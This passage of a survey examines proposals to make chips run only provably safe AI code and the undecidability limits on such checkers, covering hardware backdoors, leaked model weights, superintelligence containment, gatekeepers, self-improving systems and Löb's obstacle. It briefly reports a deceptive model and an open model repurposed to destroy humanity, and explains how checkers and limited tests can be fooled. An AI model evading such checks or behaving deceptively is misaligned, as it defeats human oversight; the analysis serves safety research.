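In Necula's scheme, the owner of each computer chooses the policy. If chips are to protect the public from their owners, somebody other than the owner has to choose it. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to the approval of medicines. Society would agree on the standards, and the hardware would enforce them automatically. Higher-level rules, such as a voting procedure, would govern any changes.

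Russell sees avoiding "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities" as an advantage of proofs. Officials would not need to approve each program, but whoever wrote the policy would decide what every new chip in the world could run, which is more power than most licensing authorities have. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this danger, warning that no technical work on safety will be enough if an AI company captures its government.

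Deciding what the policy should contain is harder because, as Russell conceded, nobody can yet write a useful criterion for existential danger. Known policies, such as staying within certain memory addresses, fall far short of one. The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and the tables determine whether the model is helpful or dangerous. A proof that the program stays within its memory is the same for a helpful model and a dangerous one. The chip would also have to require a proof about the tables, and nobody can supply one for models of this size.

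Until that changes, hardware could enforce signatures, limits on which computers a program may contact, and the absence of common security flaws. These protections are useful against theft and hacking, but they wouldn't stop a chip from running a deceptive model.

### Making developers comply

Russell thinks it is essentially impossible to police the spread of software, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments could therefore impose the check on those companies instead of on every developer. Cheaper proofs would also make the rule less of a burden for honest developers. The countries that host the factories would still have to agree, and Ammann already thinks early agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than it once seemed.

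The check also depends on the chip that runs it. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which somebody hides an extra component in a chip's design. The component stores a little charge each time a rare instruction runs, and eventually opens a back door. Ordinary tests would probably miss it because they seldom run that instruction often enough. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest secure factories, records of where each chip has been, and tamper sensors like those Omohundro wants in DNA machines. They acknowledge that an attacker could then disable a chip by setting off its sensors. Gekker and colleagues' specialists ranked tamper-proof hardware for storing a model's parameters eighth for importance, but such hardware would only keep a model from being stolen, not control what the chip runs.

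Hickey's project illustrates how far chip verification has come. Lean checked the step from the specification to the parts of the design derived from it. Other software, without Lean's guarantees, compared those parts with the circuit sent to the factory. The proof did not cover the physics of the finished chip.

### Chips already sold

A rule for new chips doesn't affect existing ones. Russell suggests that software companies could speed up the switch to the new chips by releasing versions of their software that run only on them. That would probably work for offices and households, which need updates, but it wouldn't affect someone who wants to run a dangerous model, because they can keep an old chip and a downloaded copy of the model. Tegmark and Omohundro note that the parameters of a Meta language model leaked within a week after the company gave them to researchers, and that an anonymous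 programmer turned another open model into a system with the stated goal of destroying humanity.

Governments could ask owners to install the check as a software update, but anyone with full control of a machine could remove it. Old chips take years to wear out, and in the meantime developers keep finding ways to get better results from them. The potential targets are easier to protect. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, where a verified lock works no matter what chip the attacker uses.

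## Undecidability, self-reference and the limits of any checker

A chip that runs only programs proven safe needs a program that checks other programs. In the 1930s, Alan Turing showed that no general method can answer certain questions about programs. This theorem and the others cited against such checkers are correct, but most of them rule out less than some authors suppose when they conclude that nobody can build the checkers that provably beneficial AI requires.

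### Run a program, then do harm

Turing's halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose a procedure D always did this correctly. We could then write a program G that takes a program p as input and uses D to check whether p stops when run on its own code. G then does the opposite, running forever if D outputs "stops" and stopping if D outputs "runs forever". If we run G on its own code, D's output about that run is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

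Now suppose a procedure could decide, for every program, whether it ever does harm. Take any program M and input w, and write this program:

> Run M on w in a sealed simulation. If it ever stops, open the safe.

"Open the safe" stands for any harmful action. The simulation must be sealed so that M itself can't do harm. The program then does harm exactly when M halts on w, so the procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues based their case on this argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016).

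Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. The proof starts with a program that runs forever and does nothing visible. If it lacks the property, some program Q has it, and the program "Run M on w silently, and if it stops, behave like Q" has the property exactly when M stops. If the idle program has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains an instruction to open the safe.

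Even one short program can be as hard to judge as an open problem in mathematics. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture states that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below $4 \times 10^{18}$, but they have no proof. Nobody can therefore certify that the program is safe, though a gatekeeper can still refuse to run it.

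### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that people cannot contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. Their definition of containment requires a control strategy to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it wouldn't. A strategy that also blocks some harmless actions doesn't count, although most people would be glad to have it.

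They also assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program, and wrongly infer that judging it is as hard as judging all programs. An ordinary Python interpreter can run any program too, but if engineers remove its instructions for using the network, they can prove that it never uses the network, whatever program it is running. Other questions about the interpreter remain undecidable, such as which programs will finish on it. In 2026, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly argued from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. No general method can predict everything such a system will do, but the unpredictable behaviour need not include the behaviour people want to rule out.

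To illustrate the difficulty, Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, the programs of a given size that print the most symbols before stopping. The champion among those with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 about 40 other five-state programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case and verified the proof with the proof checker Coq. People were able to solve this instance even though the general problem is undecidable.

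Alfonseca and colleagues considered and rejected limiting AI to programs that verification tools can handle. They argued that superintelligent machines will use general-purpose programming languages and take the state of the world as input, and that people will need this generality to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Using a general-purpose language doesn't prevent verification, since the seL4 developers verified code in C. Computability theory doesn't settle the serious question of whether the most useful machines can belong to a checkable class.

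### Building from a checkable class

In the 2024 debate over Dickson's critique, Omohundro gave the standard reply to arguments from the halting problem. He argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems so that a proof exists and reject any system that lacks one.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, develop one version of this reply. They propose starting from a finite set of parts with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. They emphasise the property that the system always stops. A feed-forward neural network always does, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has $L$ bits, engineers could in principle run it on all $2^L$ inputs and check every result with a judge, a program that approves or rejects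 outputs. Even a 64-bit input would require about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ runs.

A less demanding design runs the judge on each output as the network produces it, and substitutes a harmless default if the judge rejects it. The combined system provably never releases anything the judge would reject. But somebody still has to write a judge that captures what people want, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. An agent calls the network repeatedly in a loop that may never end, and a hundred individually acceptable outputs could together cause harm.

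To prevent endless loops, they propose a built-in stopping rule. A counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps works reliably. They also suggest reducing the machine's reward by a penalty that grows until it exceeds anything the machine could gain by continuing. The penalty is weaker than they claim, because it gives a machine a reason to stop only if the machine really maximises the formula.

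Melo and colleagues concede that a machine that halts may still be misaligned. Halting only means that a computer could in principle determine whether the machine is aligned, though the computation may take far too long. A proof also doesn't require halting. seL4 has a proof even though an operating system should keep running indefinitely, and the danger score for the drone that flies away from a power line bounded the risk for all time.

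### Safe programs that a rulebook misses

Rejecting every program that lacks a proof means rejecting some safe ones. Pérez-Acle studied this drawback in rulebooks, finite sets of rules in which every approval comes with a certificate that software can check.

No rulebook can certify all the safe programs and no others. If one did, we could take a program that runs M on w and then does something unsafe, so that it is safe exactly when M never stops on w. We could then run M on w while searching for a certificate that the program is safe. Either M would stop or we would find a certificate, so we could always determine whether M stops, which no algorithm can do for every M and w.

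Some requirements are even harder to check than "never open the safe". The table shows whether a rulebook can confirm every violation, or every case of compliance, without ever being wrong:

| Requirement | Every violation | Every case of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

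Watching a program will show that it has opened the safe, but it can't show that the program will never answer a waiting customer, because the answer might come tomorrow. These limits apply to a checker that must handle every program. Many individual programs, such as one that only returns the number 7, have easy proofs.

For any given rulebook, Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that it misses:

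> Search for a certificate, under this rulebook, that this program is safe. If the search finds one, open the safe.

A sound rulebook never certifies a program that opens the safe, so it can't certify this one. The search therefore never succeeds and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe even though the rulebook can't confirm it. If the rulebook's checker is $n$ bits long, the program is longer by only a constant number of bits. Adding a rule to cover this program creates a new rulebook, which can't certify another program of the same kind. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. Each consisted of the checker plus about 940 characters, and none opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

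Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that an unprovable safety property can be violated doesn't apply here, because this program can run for an unlimited time.

Refusing this program is no loss, because it does nothing useful. If somebody attached it to a useful program, they could remove it and submit the useful part alone. The real loss comes from refusing useful programs whose safety depends on a fact that nobody can prove, and the theorem doesn't show how common these are.

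Pérez-Acle also ran 2.2 million random programs to see how often a short test misses harm in ordinary code. About 1.6% of the programs he could classify opened the safe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of those that opened the safe. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But an untrusted AI system doesn't write programs at random, and it could easily delay the harm beyond any fixed number of steps.

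### What a time limit changes

A time limit makes all these questions decidable, because a checker can run the program until the limit. However, no checker that is always right can be much faster than that. A program could run the checker on its own code, open the safe if the checker approves it, and otherwise do nothing. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within the limit, the checker's verdict is wrong.

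Pérez-Acle tried this with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. A checker that simulated programs for half the allowed time was wrong about its own adversary at every limit, and one that simulated them for the full time was always right. A machine with 100 bits of memory can go through $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$, before it has to repeat one. An always-correct checker would need roughly that many steps in the worst case, so it helps little in practice that real computers are finite.

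A checker that may decline to answer, as in proof-carrying code, avoids this problem. Pérez-Acle describes what such a gatekeeper can guarantee with three sets:

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

$P$ is the set of permitted programs, $O$ the set the gatekeeper must admit, and $A$ the set it does admit. If $O$ has to equal $P$, no gatekeeper can meet any of the three requirements in the table. Engineers can avoid this impossibility by requiring the gatekeeper to admit fewer programs. If $O$ contains only programs in some simple standard form, for example, a gatekeeper may be able to admit all of them and no harmful program.

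Engineers can also choose requirements for which an observable event shows whether they have been met. "Publish a signed record before acting" is one of Pérez-Acle's examples. "Answer every customer eventually" becomes checkable if engineers add a deadline and limit the number of customers. The household robot's formulas already had deadlines, so undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from checking them in a finite world model, though the check may take a lot of computation.

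### Accurate, trusted and as good as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three properties in their title. The first version of the paper called these properties safety, trust and artificial general intelligence. The names in the 2026 revision fit the definitions better:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, though it may decline to answer.
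- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

Take a system A that judges whether programs stop. For simplicity, assume that A makes no random choices and always finishes. Now consider this program:

> Run A on this program. If A answers "stops", run forever. Otherwise, stop.

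If A answered "stops", it would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives that answer, and the program does stop. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops. A can't give the correct answer, so it doesn't reason at human level.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other properties of programs, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also relax the accuracy requirement, so that A's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. Even then, A has to decline to answer about some program that provably stops with probability at least 99%.

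The people in this proof succeed because they take "A is accurate" as an axiom, which A can't use in the same way. Another machine with that axiom could solve the problem too, so success doesn't depend on being human. That machine would fail on a similar program about itself, as would a person who had to judge a program that depended on their own answer. If A is not accurate, the people who trust it have reasoned from a false premise and proved nothing about the program.

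These definitions require more than provably beneficial AI needs. A gatekeeper has to be accurate, and people need good reason to trust it, but it can decline to answer as often as necessary. The theorem allows such a gatekeeper. A household robot can likewise be beneficial without solving every problem its owner can solve. The theorem does rule out a single machine that people trust completely and that matches them on every question, including questions about itself.

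### Machines that rewrite themselves

A proof about the current version of a system does not cover later versions if the system can change its own code. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study a gate that decides whether to accept each update. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input and scores 0 otherwise, and the current version scores 0. Consider an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. If the gate accepts this update, it has accepted something that is no improvement, and if it rejects the update, it has missed a real improvement. So no gate can accept all the improvements and nothing else. This is also true of gates that make random choices, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

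Moser and colleagues note that the mathematics is classical, and they prove their three main theorems in Lean. They don't rule out a cautious gate that accepts only updates with a proof of improvement. They also show that if the gate considers a finite list of updates and runs each for a fixed number of steps, it can reliably find one that improves the score *within those steps*.

That limited score can be misleading. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the limited score and lowers the true one. For example, if a chatbot's gate tests only conversations of up to 100 messages, it would accept a series of updates that each improve those conversations but make longer ones worse.

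*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, preprint, June 2026) makes a much stronger claim, concluding that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. Its main theorem, a correct application of Rice's theorem, concerns fixed update rules that turn each program into its next version. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and the program that never gives any output is unsafe both before and after the update, then no procedure can decide for every program whether the update preserves that program's status as safe or unsafe.

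The preprint then infers that even when we know a system is safe now, no procedure can tell whether it will be safe after the update. The preprint's own example refutes this. A program there is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the update removes its answers to every input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so a procedure that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The only hard part is telling whether the program was safe *before* the update, which we are supposed to know already.

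A certificate can also remain valid while the system keeps changing. If every version must pass its outputs through the same verified filter, and no update can alter that filter, no version can release anything the filter forbids. The preprint acknowledges that its theorem doesn't apply to sufficiently restricted update rules.

The preprint's argument against supervision is no better. The argument is that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a self-modifying general AI, and so would need its own supervisor, without end. But Metamath's 300-line checker doesn't modify itself, and it can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself. The preprint is right that any method that looks only at a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs can pass a program that misbehaves on others. That is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to proofs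 that use the program's code.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it is designing a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The agent could try to prove that the successor's actions will be safe by showing that the successor acts only on proofs and that whatever it proves is true, but Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving the second claim.

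Let $T$ be the agent's axioms and rules, and let $\text{Prov}(X)$ mean that $T$ proves the statement $X$. In the form that *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives, the theorem is that if $T$ is at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic, then

$$\text{if } T \vdash \text{Prov}(X) \to X, \text{ then } T \vdash X$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". So $T$ can prove "If I can prove $X$, then $X$ is true" only for statements $X$ that it can prove anyway. If it could prove this for every statement, it could do so for $0 = 1$. It would then prove that $0 = 1$, which no consistent system does.

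The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\text{Prov}(X) \to X$. Let $T'$ be $T$ with the extra axiom that $X$ is false.
2. $T'$ proves that $T$ has no proof of $X$, since such a proof would make $X$ true.
3. $T$ has no proof of $X$ exactly when $T'$ is consistent. So $T'$ proves its own consistency.
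4. By Gödel's theorem, $T'$ must be inconsistent. The assumption that $X$ is false therefore leads to a contradiction in $T$, so $T$ proves $X$.

For the agent, $X$ is the statement "this action is safe". Unless the agent can already prove that the action is safe, it can't prove that the successor's proof of safety would be correct. To approve the successor on the grounds that its proofs are correct, the agent would have to check all the successor's actions in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine about to rewrite its own code has the same problem, and can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

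### Agents that build other agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which build successors of their own kind. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises their result as showing that an agent can prove its successor's theory is consistent only if that theory is weaker than the agent's own.

For example, let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $T_{k+1}$ be $T_k$ plus the axiom that everything $T_k$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, and so on. After three generations the line ends with an agent that uses $T_0$ and can't approve any successor in this way.

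Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two constructions that avoid this decline. In both, each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength. Löb's theorem therefore rules out the simplest design, in which every agent uses the same theory and proves it sound, but it doesn't make endless chains of agents impossible.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explained why the problem matters in a 2015 report on what they called Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A machine that could predict every action of a more intelligent successor would already be as intelligent as the successor, so a less intelligent machine has to judge its successor on general grounds. Fallenstein and Soares thought real machines were unlikely to act purely on formal proofs, but considered proof the best model then available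 of such general reasoning.

Trusting successors too readily causes a different problem, which researchers call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point. Each day it can reason that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it itself. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses it. A fixed deadline prevents this, because the last agent before the deadline has nobody to leave the task to.

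Later researchers have both used Löb's theorem and tried to avoid it. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version for agents with limited memory and computing time, which makes the theorem relevant to real computers. He applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let $X$ be "both cooperate". If $X$ has a proof, both programs will find one and cooperate, so $X$ is true. This argument establishes $\text{Prov}(X) \to X$, so by Löb's theorem $X$ has a proof. The two programs therefore cooperate, although neither was written to assume that the other would.

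*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead gives agents a logic of belief in which Löb's theorem doesn't hold, so the obstacle doesn't arise. It leaves open whether agents built on such a logic would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent's belief is also no longer the same as ordinary mathematical proof, so the guarantees of ordinary proof checkers don't automatically apply to it.

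Gatekeepers mostly avoid the obstacle, because a new controller needs a certificate that a fixed checker accepts, not its predecessor's approval. This works only if no version of the system can rewrite the checker. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* likewise mentions limiting which parts of its code a machine may change. The drawback is that the system can't skip the individual certificates by arguing in general that its successors have good judgement.

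People still have to trust the checker's axioms. By Löb's theorem, Lean can't prove that everything Lean proves is true. Mathematicians rely on Lean because they accept its axioms on other grounds, including years of use without finding a contradiction. If a future system needed stronger axioms to prove its designs safe, people would have to decide whether to add them, and the old axioms couldn't prove that the larger set was consistent.
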